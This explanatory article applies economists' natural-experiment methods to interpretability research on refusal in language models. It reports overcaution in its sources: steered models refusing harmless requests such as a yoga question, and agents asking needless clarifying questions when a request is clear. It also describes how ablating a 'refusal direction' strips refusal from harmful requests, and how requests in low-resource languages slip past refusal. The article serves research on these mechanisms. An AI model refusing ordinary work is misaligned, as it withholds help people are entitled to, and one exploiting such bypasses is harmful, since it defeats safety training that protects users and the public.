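# Natural model failures as quasi-experiments for locating refusal, honesty and deception mechanisms

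## What is a natural experiment, and how could a model's failure be one?

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones, but this training works unevenly. For example, a model may refuse a request in English but answer it fully in Swahili. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the requests in high-resource languages, which have a lot of text on the web, and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Yoruba.

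This gap may arise because the model's internal computation doesn't mark the Swahili request as harmful, or because it does but the mark fails to trigger a refusal. These two faults need different repairs, but behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

Models show other inconsistencies of this sort. They may refuse an open question but answer its multiple-choice version, or refuse a prompt once and comply on the next try. These accidents interest researchers who want to find the mechanism of refusal or honesty, meaning the internal components and steps that produce the behaviour. Each one gives them two runs that should have ended the same way but did not, so any difference inside the model between the two runs is a possible cause. For decades, economists have reasoned from accidents, which they call natural experiments, and they know a good deal about how this reasoning can go wrong.

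### Two natural experiments from economics

Suppose an economist wants to know whether military service lowers a man's later earnings. Comparing veterans with other men won't answer the question, because men with poor civilian prospects are probably more likely to enlist, and they would have earned less anyway. Civilian prospects are a confounder because they influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Choosing soldiers at random would remove the confounder. An economist can't do that, but the United States government came close during the Vietnam War, when it used a lottery to set the order in which men were drafted.

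*Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) uses the Vietnam draft lottery as one of its main examples of a natural experiment. *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (Angrist, 1990) had already analyzed it in detail. Officials randomly assigned every birthdate a number from 1 to 365. The Defense Department later announced a ceiling (195 in 1970, 95 in 1972) and could draft only men whose numbers fell below it. The treatment, or supposed cause, is military service, and the outcome is civilian earnings years later. The source of variation is the lottery number, which changed a man's chance of serving and had no connection with his prospects. Econometricians call such a source of variation an instrument.

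Before the lotteries, men with low and high numbers earned the same. Afterwards, white men eligible for the draft earned 2 to 3% less than ineligible white men. That figure averages over everyone eligible, including the many who never served. Angrist therefore divided it by how much eligibility raised the share of men who served, and estimated a loss of about 15% for white veterans in the early 1980s. For nonwhite men, the differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

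Even in this unusually clean case, the estimate applies only to men whose service depended on the draft lottery, because most of those who served in Vietnam were volunteers who would have gone whatever their number. It also applies only to a limited period. *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription* (2011) followed the same kind of earnings records through 2007 and found that the penalty had largely disappeared by the early 1990s.

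Angrist and Krueger's other example uses school attendance laws. Most American states required children to start school in the calendar year in which they turned six, and let them leave on their sixteenth birthday. A child born in January therefore started school older than a child born in December and reached the leaving age with less schooling. Here the treatment is years of schooling, the outcome is earnings, and the source of variation is quarter of birth. Men born in the first quarter had about a tenth of a year less schooling than men born later in the year, and earned about 1% less. (The article prints 0.1%, which is inconsistent with its own arithmetic.) Dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap gives an earnings gain of about 10% for each extra year at school. Angrist and Krueger also looked at men with college degrees, whose schooling was not affected by the leaving age. Among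 them, quarter of birth had no relation to schooling or earnings, which is what we would expect if the school laws caused the gaps among other men.

Behind both examples stands a way of thinking about causes that statisticians call potential outcomes. Every man has two possible earnings figures: Y(1), what he would earn if he served, and Y(0), what he would earn if he did not. The effect of service on him is the difference between them. Write D = 1 for a man who served and D = 0 for one who did not; then the earnings that anyone can observe are

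Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

The formula gives Y(1), earnings with military service, for veterans and Y(0), earnings without it, for everyone else. Researchers never see both outcomes for the same man, so they can't observe the effect of service on him. They have to compare groups, and the comparison is fair only if the untreated group shows what the treated group would have earned without treatment. Random assignment ensures this on average, while in a natural experiment researchers rely on circumstances to have done the same.

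Researchers disagree about how closely circumstances must imitate a lottery. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, found the term used for at least three things: a real randomisation carried out by someone other than the researcher, an assignment that merely looks "as if" random, and almost any comparison of a treated with an untreated group. The draft lottery meets the strictest of these standards, but quarter of birth does not, because nobody assigned birthdays at random. In common usage, a natural experiment is a comparison in which circumstances outside the researcher's control assigned the treatment in a way close to random, while a quasi-experiment is any study that estimates a causal effect without random assignment, using a design meant to stand in for it. Titiunik objects to the phrase "close to random" because in most natural experiments nobody knows the probability of every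 possible assignment, as the researcher does in a controlled experiment. In her view, no degree of resemblance to random assignment makes up for that.

### The inside of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the token's vector. This running total, which every layer reads, is called the residual stream. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations.

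After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gets the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another. In chat models, a few fixed marker tokens follow the user's instruction and signal that the reply should begin. Researchers often read activations at these tokens because the model has processed the whole request but has not yet started its reply.

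Some methods only observe the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property from the activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A difference in means is a cruder method, in which the researcher averages the activations over each of two groups of runs and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector, which gives a direction in activation space.

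Other methods change the activations and watch the output. Ablation removes a component or a direction. For a direction r of length one and an activation x, it computes

x′ = x − (x · r) r,

which deletes whatever part of x lies along r and leaves the rest alone. Steering adds a multiple of r during generation. Patching copies an activation from one run into another, for example from a run that ended in refusal into one that did not. All of these are designed interventions: deliberate changes to the model's internal state, made to see how the output changes.

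Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about model internals should be stated in the language of causal inference. They use refusal to show what each kind of evidence can establish. A successful probe shows that a researcher can decode refusal from a layer, but the layer may not produce the refusal, because an earlier state could cause both the decoded signal and the refusal. An ablation that lowers refusal shows that the change has this effect on the tested prompts. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for other prompts.

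### One refusal direction, then several

The best-known result about refusal came from combining a difference in means with ablation and steering. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then took the difference between the averages to get a candidate direction at every layer and every marker position after the instruction. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour. Ablating this direction sharply reduced refusal on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and replied that yoga could be dangerous.

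This was strong evidence that the direction affected refusal, since removing it suppressed refusal and adding it induced refusal in every model. It was less clear what the direction represented. It came from comparing harmful requests, nearly all of which the models refused, with harmless requests, which they typically answered, so the comparison could not separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that "refusal direction" was a functional label and that the vector might equally represent "harm" or "danger".

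Separating harmfulness from refusal requires cases where one occurs without the other, and a model's mistakes are such cases. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused, then compared their activations with those of other requests. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for an accepted harmful request were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last marker token before the reply, they were closer to those for requests the model had answered. The model therefore seems to encode harmfulness at the first position and the decision to refuse at the second.

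This evidence is observational, and the harmful requests that slip through may be unusual in other ways, such as being milder or oddly worded. Zhao and colleagues therefore added an intervention, which gave causal support to the distinction the mistakes had suggested. They followed each harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, worded so that a model that judged the instruction harmful would have to begin its answer with an agreeable word rather than "No". Steering along the direction from the earlier position changed the answer to say that the instruction was harmful. Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", though the same steering readily produces refusals when no such question follows the instruction.

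Later studies also questioned whether refusal has only one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) replaced the subtraction with an optimisation procedure that searches for vectors able to control refusal. They found cones of such vectors, in which every positive combination of the basis directions also controls refusal. They also found that two directions at right angles can still interfere, because removing one alters the other in later layers, and they identified several refusal directions that pass a stricter test of independence. However, the search selects vectors for their control over refusal, whether or not the model relies on them when it runs without intervention.

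In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) went back to differences in means and computed one for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons, because a request was beyond the model's abilities, or because it was too vague to answer. Typical pairs of these directions scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Ablation was more selective, as removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

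A comparison with better-matched prompts points to a partly shared mechanism. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same form: one that the model should refuse because it cannot know the answer, one that it should refuse on safety grounds, and an answerable twin for each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. The 2024 finding that one direction can switch refusal on or off in many models still stands, but the evidence does not support the stronger reading that refusal has a single internal cause.

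### From draft numbers to prompts

The parts of a natural experiment have counterparts in a model. The unit is a prompt or a single run of a prompt, rather than a man as in the draft lottery. Language, answer format or the random draws of sampling take the place of the lottery number. The supposed cause is an internal state, and the outcome is a refusal or a lie.

| Case | Unit | Source of variation | Supposed cause | Outcome |
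|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft lottery | A man of draft age | Lottery number | Military service | Later earnings |
| Quarter of birth | A man subject to school laws | Date of birth | Years of schooling | Earnings |
| Language | A request in one language | English or Swahili, for example | Activation along a harmfulness direction | Refusal or compliance |
| Answer format | A question in one format | Open-ended or multiple-choice | Activation along a refusal direction | Refusal or an answer |
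| Repeated sampling | One run of one prompt | Random choice of tokens | The internal state once the runs diverge | Refusal, compliance or a lie |

Model failures most closely resemble natural experiments when they come from sampling, because a random number generator makes the draws. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses sampling this way to study task failures, not refusals. It analyzes records of 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times with software tools. In 515 of 2,286 pairings of a model with a task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain these mixed results, because both stay the same within a pairing. The successful attempts kept closer to the set of tools used in most of the successful runs by other models, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

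Lee reads this as a causal effect of straying from the usual tools, but the sampler randomised only tokens, which affected the choice of tools and much else. A run that has already gone wrong for some other reason may well use unusual tools to try to recover, and then the straying would be a symptom of the failure.

Failures that depend on a prompt's language or format are less like a lottery, because the researcher chooses the translations or formats to compare. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, compares open-ended with multiple-choice questions and measures how closely the activations on each align with a refusal direction. The accident happened earlier, when training left the model reacting differently to versions of a request that should get the same reaction. Those versions may also differ in ways other than the one being studied.

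A more cautious name for all these comparisons is "natural contrast". In a natural contrast, a researcher compares two or more ordinary runs that differ in outcome, without altering the model's internals. Whether a contrast is also a natural experiment depends on what else changed along with the supposed cause, and econometricians have worked out conditions for judging that.

Another difference from the economists' cases is that someone who compares a refusal with a compliance usually does not know which internal state is the cause, so the comparison has to help find it among a very large number of candidates. Angrist knew before he began that military service was the cause he wanted to study, and the lottery helped him measure its effect.

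When a model's weights are public, a researcher with enough computing power can record every activation, set any of them to a chosen value and run the same prompt again. Under greedy decoding, the two runs differ only because of that change, so the researcher observes both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), for a single prompt. An economist studying the effects of military service can observe only one of the two for each person.

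Natural contrasts are still useful even with this much access. Setting a variable shows what follows when it takes that value, but not what the variable represents or whether ordinary refusals depend on it. For example, steering along any of the 11 directions studied by Joad and colleagues changed refusal, so steering could not show which of them produced a particular refusal.

Even a complete record of a model's activations can leave their meaning ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so that no analysis of a model's activations on those texts can separate the two. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when studying Qwen3-1.7B's refusals to answer factual questions. A probe trained to distinguish these refusals from wrong answers detected the typical opening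 words of a refusal. The difference in mean activations between the same two groups also reflected the topic of the questions and how current their subject matter was.

Failures are useful here because they can separate properties that usually occur together, as the accepted harmful requests did for harmfulness and refusal. But they also introduce new differences that occur together. A request in Swahili differs from its English version in its tokens, its grammar and the amount of training text in its language, as well as in whatever makes the model answer it. Nearly every activation will differ between the two runs, and many of those differences are probably unrelated to refusal.

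## What must be true before a failure can point to a mechanism?

Because so many activations differ between a refused request and its answered translation, a researcher looking for the cause needs to ask three questions about any one component:

- Can changing the component change the behaviour?
- Does the component differ between failing and successful runs?
- Does that difference account for the failure?

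Disabling a component can cause a failure even if that component didn't cause the failure being studied, and a component that behaves differently during a failure may not be its cause. For example, cutting the fuel line will stop any car, but a car that breaks down may have an intact fuel line. Its warning light may be on while a working car's is off, but removing the bulb won't repair the car.

### Changing a behaviour without explaining it

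Researchers often take a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a behaviour comes from. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness. An earlier method had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units within its attention layers. Steering at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering at random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as retraining across all the heads. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and the probes had rated none of those five highly.

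*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit at one site doesn't show that the behaviour depends on that site, or that an edit elsewhere would fail.

The same problem affects refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction could switch safety refusals on or off in two models, but that several distinct directions gave comparable control. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for five other traits and concludes that a steering effect does not show which direction represents the trait.

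According to *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), refusal vectors obtained in different ways act through similar circuits, which contain about 10% of the model's connections. These many directions may therefore be different ways of influencing the same circuitry. But a particular failure could still begin elsewhere, for instance in an earlier layer that never sends this circuitry the right signal.

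A component can also hold the information that seems relevant without influencing the decision. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask needless questions. Each agent received a one-line task and a workspace of three items, and had to act or ask for clarification. The agents often asked which item the user meant when only one fitted the description. An obvious explanation is that they mistook a clear request for an ambiguous one.

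In four of the five model families, this explanation was wrong. A probe of the activations showed that the model represented the request as clear even in runs where the agent asked a question anyway, and changing this internal belief did not change the decision. Zavattari and colleagues found a different direction by comparing needless questions with direct actions. Pushing the activations strongly along it turned 72 to 100% of the failures into correct actions, while random directions corrected at most one. In the fifth family, Phi-4, the needless questions were associated with a different internal belief about the request.

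### The share of the gap

To measure how far a difference accounts for a failure, a researcher can give the failing run the value that the component had in the successful run. Suppose Y is a score for the outcome, such as the probability of refusing. Then

share of the gap = (Y after patching − Y in the failing run) / (Y in the successful run − Y in the failing run).

The share is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the successful outcome completely.

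This is a form of mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied to language models. The paper gives the example of a drug that affects patients directly and also changes whether they take aspirin, which has its own effect. Aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect passes through it. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug and an internal component to the aspirin.

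*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) applied a similar measure to ordinary failures. The models could write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly, and the 541 prompts contained checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas. In the Qwen3 models, 10 to 20% of prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other. Patching activations from the passing run into the failing run fixed 32 to 58% of the failures involving exact form and 14 to 40% of those involving planning across the whole answer. These figures are averages over layers for four model sizes. They are a coarser version of the share because they are based on the number of prompts rescued, not on how far each score moved.

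Rescuing a failing run with a patch is weak evidence for a mechanism without control patches, because inserting almost any activation from elsewhere may disturb the run enough to change its answer. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports patching one common site in each model to try to rescue failures. The patch beat every control at the same position in 17 of 39 comparisons, but beat every control at any site or layer in only seven.

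Another difficulty is that the shares of different components need not add up to 100%. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They gave GPT-2, a small early language model, a task where it must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and compared normal prompts with corrupted ones that lacked the clue to the answer. When they copied one attention head's activation from the normal run into the corrupted run, the model's preference for the right name rose by 2.575. When they copied the head's corrupted activation into the normal run, the preference fell by only 0.294.

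Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. Copying the successful value into a failing run shows what the component can contribute when the rest of the model is in its failing state. Copying the failing value into a successful run shows what the model loses when everything else is working, and here other heads largely made up for the loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore split the total effect into three parts:

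total effect = effect through the component + effect through everything else + interaction.

The interaction is the part that depends on both at once. For this head it was −2.281, the difference between the two results.

Interaction between components can also hide causes. If either of two components is enough to produce an outcome, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such redundancy is common in neural networks and that one-at-a-time tests systematically miss it. A component may also need others in order to have much effect. In GPT-2, some attention heads had almost no effect when restored alone but mattered when the heads that depend on them were also working.

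Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that how large the interaction can be depends on how far apart the two runs are. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions of patching ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the names task, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation fell to 0.15 in a larger version of GPT-2. A share of the gap is therefore easier to interpret when the failing and successful runs are close. Two samples of the same prompt are close until they diverge, but an English request and its Swahili translation are much further apart.

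### From a source of variation to an outcome

Economists can't patch a supposed cause, M, so they estimate its effect on an outcome, Y, from a source of variation, Z. In the language case, Z is the language of the request, M is an internal state and Y is refusal.

```
source of variation Z  --->  internal state M  --->  outcome Y
                                    ^                    ^
                                    |                    |
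                                    +-- other causes U --+
```

U stands for confounders, such as the topic of the request. Variation that comes from Z avoids them if three conditions hold:

1. Z shifts M.
2. Z is assigned as if at random, so it has no connection with U.
3. Z reaches Y only through M. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.

The draft lottery met the first two conditions, but the exclusion restriction is harder to be sure of. It would fail if, for example, men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft and later earned more because of their degrees.

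Researchers can check directly whether Z shifts M and look for signs that the assignment was not random. They can't prove the exclusion restriction from the data, but they can sometimes refute it, as Angrist and Krueger tried to do by looking at college graduates. In another of Angrist and Krueger's examples, weather in Brazil changes the supply of coffee but may still be a bad instrument for learning how price affects demand. Professional buyers who follow the weather may adjust their stocks before prices move, in which case the weather affects demand directly.

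Model failures can violate the same conditions. A translation may change more than the state under study, a new answer format may introduce confounders, and keeping only the prompts whose outcomes flip can undo random assignment.

When all three conditions hold, the effect of M on Y is the Wald ratio:

effect of M on Y = (change in average Y when Z changes) / (change in average M when Z changes).

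In this example with invented numbers, a researcher takes a large set of harmful requests and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to give it to a model in English or in translation. M, the activation along a harmfulness direction, averages 4 in English and 3 in translation. The model refuses 90% of the English requests and 60% of the translated ones. The Wald ratio is (90 − 60) / (4 − 3) = 30, so each unit of M appears to add 30 percentage points of refusal.

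Translation might also lower refusal by 10 points in some other way, perhaps because the model has seen few refusals in that language. M would then account for only 20 of the 30 points, and the ratio would overstate its effect by half. The error grows when Z barely shifts M. If M fell by only 0.1, that would lower refusal by 2 points. The other route would still lower it by 10, so the ratio would be 12 / 0.1 = 120 points per unit, six times the true effect. Angrist and Krueger warn that a bad instrument can mislead more than the simple comparison it was meant to improve.

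The coin toss ensures that the two groups of requests are alike, but not that language affects refusal only through M.

A model researcher can test what the economist has to assume. In the example, she can set M to 4 in the translated runs. If refusal rises from 60 to 80%, the share of the gap is 20/30, or two thirds, and the remaining third must involve something other than M. The Wald ratio is correct only if that share is 100%. (This assumes that the effects simply add up, without the interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe.)

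Even a researcher who can set M directly still needs the comparison between languages, because M's contribution to a failure depends on how much M changed as well as on how strongly it affects refusal:

contribution to the gap = effect per unit of M × difference in M between the runs.

Suppose another component could shift refusal by 50 points per unit but has the same value in both languages. It affects refusal more strongly than M, yet it contributes nothing to this gap. Only the natural contrast can reveal this, because it alone shows which components differ between the languages.

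### The ladder of causal claims

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models into the three levels of a "causal ladder" that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. Evidence at one level is not enough for a claim at the next. Their refusal example covers all three:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | A researcher can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces refusal |
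| Intervention | Does changing these activations change refusal? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model wrongly answered, what change would have caused a refusal? | A particular change would have caused it in this run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

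Whether a component differs between failures and successes is a question about association. Whether it can change the behaviour is a question about intervention, and whether it accounts for a particular failure is a counterfactual question.

Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. The researcher works out the background conditions that produced the observed run, changes the variable of interest, and predicts the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, because the researcher lacks a structural model, meaning a full account of how the variables determine one another.

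This seems too strict for raw activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that a neural network can serve as a structural model, with the input as the background condition and the activations as the variables. Random noise can be another background condition. If a researcher reruns the same prompt with the same random draws and changes one activation, everything that should stay fixed does.

The objection is stronger when the claim is about concepts. Researchers have no agreed formula connecting "the model judges this request harmful" to particular activations. A patched rerun shows what the model would have done with different activations, but we need a further argument to show that those activations correspond to a different judgement.

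Natural contrasts can help supply that argument. Joshi and colleagues list natural variation, alongside interventions and built-in assumptions, as a source of evidence about what a model's activations represent. They also suggest treating failed attempts to edit a model as natural experiments. But without a follow-up intervention, a contrast shows only an association. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses records of a model's ordinary reasoning to select candidate features, then changes the residual stream to test whether they matter.

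Papers on model internals often use wording that goes beyond their evidence. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 185 claims from 50 papers and compare each claim's wording with the method behind it. They found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, most often because a paper with evidence from interventions used terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure fell to 47% when they excused wording that may only be convention. The classifiers agreed only moderately, so these figures should be read as "about half".

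### "Validation is not identification"

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers often report a measure of success, such as a large effect from patching, without stating the identification assumptions that would make it evidence for a particular mechanism. These are conditions that must hold for the data to determine a causal quantity, as the exclusion restriction must for the Wald ratio. A large patching effect, for example, may have travelled along a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal runs.

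In a review of ten papers on model internals, chosen to cover several methods, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in part. None included a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false, though three offered a partial check. Five treated a measure of success as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats.

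One person coded those ten papers. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently, and again neither found a dedicated section. The coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), varied with the question:

| What the coders judged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim the abstract makes | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper discloses its assumptions | 0.26 |
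| Whether it tests its claim in a way that could refute it | 0.52 |
| Whether it substitutes validation for identification | 0.43 |

The number of papers that made the substitution was 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

The larger audit is weaker evidence than "none out of 30" suggests, because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. An abstract rarely shows whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The audit of ten papers did use the main texts, but its sample was small and not random. Together the audits make it plausible that such sections are rare, but they don't show how rare.

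Lin and Liu's proposed remedy does not depend on the exact count. They ask authors to:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
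5. discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become a formality, but the sections would still be useful in studies of natural failures. An author who had to write "language affects refusal only through this direction" would probably see at once that the claim needs a test, and could report the share of the gap as that test.

### Does intervention already settle the question?

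Model researchers can set any activation and observe the result, so they largely don't need quasi-experimental methods to learn what a component does. There is little reason to estimate an effect with a Wald ratio when a direct test is available, although direct tests can also mislead, for instance by putting a model into states it never reaches on its own. Explaining a failure that has already happened is a different task.

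Statisticians call these two tasks finding the "effects of causes" and the "causes of effects". *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) argues that they need different tools. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1843 that the effects of causes are generally much easier to study.

*The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates the difference with a woman called Ann and a trial in which 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. If Ann is deciding whether to take an aspirin, these figures are all she needs. If she has already taken one and recovered, they can't settle whether the aspirin was the reason. Of every 100 people who took it, 30 recovered, and about 12 of the 100 would have recovered without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, aspirin caused 18 of the 30 recoveries, or 60%.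 But aspirin may have prevented some of the 12 from recovering, in which case it caused more than 18 of the recoveries, possibly all 30. Even a perfect trial therefore leaves the probability between 60 and 100%.

*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that even complete experimental evidence about every link in a causal chain may only modestly narrow the possible range for the probability that the cause produced the outcome.

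A person who has taken an aspirin can't go back and skip it, but a researcher can rerun a model with the same prompt and random draws to find out whether a given change would have turned a particular failure into a success. The researcher still has to decide which change to make, and a strong enough change can alter many decisions, whatever originally caused them.

The agents that asked needless questions show how much this choice matters. Zavattari and colleagues corrected 72 to 100% of the failures only when they pushed the activation past its average in successful runs, by the full distance between the failing and successful averages. Setting it to the successful average corrected 75% of the failures in Phi-4 but only 12 to 20% in the other four families. Every patched run had failed and every comparison run had succeeded, so these percentages are also shares of the gap. In those four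 families, the direction could control most of the decisions, but its ordinary variation accounted for at most a fifth of the failures.

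## What have natural experiments on language models and brains achieved so far?

Researchers have used economists' methods for studying natural experiments to estimate precisely how a training choice affects a language model, but they have not found where in the model the effect arises. Neurologists have spent a century and a half inferring the functions of brain areas from accidental damage. Their task is closer to locating a refusal mechanism, and they have learned that it is easy to get the location wrong.

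### An arbitrary cutoff

Before a language model reads a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "hello", the model reads the word as one token. If it doesn't, the tokeniser may split the word into "he" and "llo". The characters are the same either way, so a perfect model would give them the same probability. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured how far real models depart from this by estimating how much a string's probability changes when the vocabulary includes it as a single token.

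Frequency confounds a comparison between strings inside the vocabulary and strings outside it. Tokenisers pick their vocabulary largely by frequency, so "hello" gets a token and the musical term "appoggiatura" does not. A model would probably predict "hello" better even if the tokeniser split both words, because it has seen "hello" far more often. Showing the model "hello" as one token and as several doesn't help, because it has only trained on one of those forms. Training a second model for every word would take too much compute.

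Lesci and colleagues found a way around this in the way tokenisers build their vocabularies. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used algorithm, starts with single characters and then repeats two steps:

1. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text.
2. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary.

The algorithm stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. The order of the merges ranks the candidate tokens, and the chosen size sets an arbitrary cutoff in that ranking. Candidates just above and just below the cutoff are about equally common, but only those above it become tokens.

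Economists call a comparison at such a cutoff a regression discontinuity. It rests on a continuity assumption: without the effect of inclusion, the outcome would change smoothly with rank. Any sudden jump at the cutoff must then come from inclusion. Few candidates lie exactly at the cutoff, so Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000 around it and fitted the equation

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × W.

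Here f is a straight line that captures the smooth trend, W is 1 for candidates in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest, and ψ is the size of the jump. The researchers ran the algorithm past the cutoff to learn which candidates would have come next. They also had to train their own models, because developers rarely publish this part of the ranking.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside. The difference is 2.88 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so having its own token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenisers, cites the smaller model's result as causal evidence of an increase of "up to" 17 times.

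The effect also changed during training in a way Lesci and colleagues did not expect. The gap was huge at the start because an untrained model spreads its probability evenly, giving one token a probability of 1/32,000 and a sequence of two tokens the square of that. The gap fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps, then slowly grew again as the model improved.

This is a cleaner design than the draft lottery in one respect. A low lottery number only raised a man's chance of serving, whereas a candidate's rank settles whether it becomes a token. The estimate also held up when the researchers replaced the straight line with more flexible curves, and when they changed the window, provided it contained at least 1,000 candidates on each side. Strictly, it applies only to strings near the cutoff, in small models trained mostly on English. (Tokenisers tend to split text in low-resource languages into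 more pieces, so changing a prompt's language changes this too.)

Regression discontinuity measures the total effect of inclusion, so the result does not identify the mechanism behind the jump. The jump might occur because the model has to make one correct prediction instead of two, or because a single token has its own learned vector.

### Before and after training on a text

The same group had already borrowed another method from economics to study memorisation. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much training on a text improves a model's ability to predict that text. Some texts may simply be easy to predict, and a model gets better at predicting most texts as it trains, so neither a high score on a training text nor an improvement after training on it is enough to measure this effect.

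Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing two changes:

memorisation = change in score on trained texts − change in score on held-out texts.

The method measures both changes from just before the model trains on the texts to some later point. In an example with invented numbers, the average log-probability of the trained texts rises from −300 to −280, while that of the held-out texts rises from −310 to −295. The gains are 20 and 15, so 5 of the 20 comes from training on those particular texts. The trained texts were easier from the start, but this doesn't affect the result because the method uses only changes.

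The method assumes that the model would have improved equally on both groups of texts if it had trained on neither (parallel trends). This is plausible when developers assign texts to the groups at random, and it can hold even if one group is harder. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

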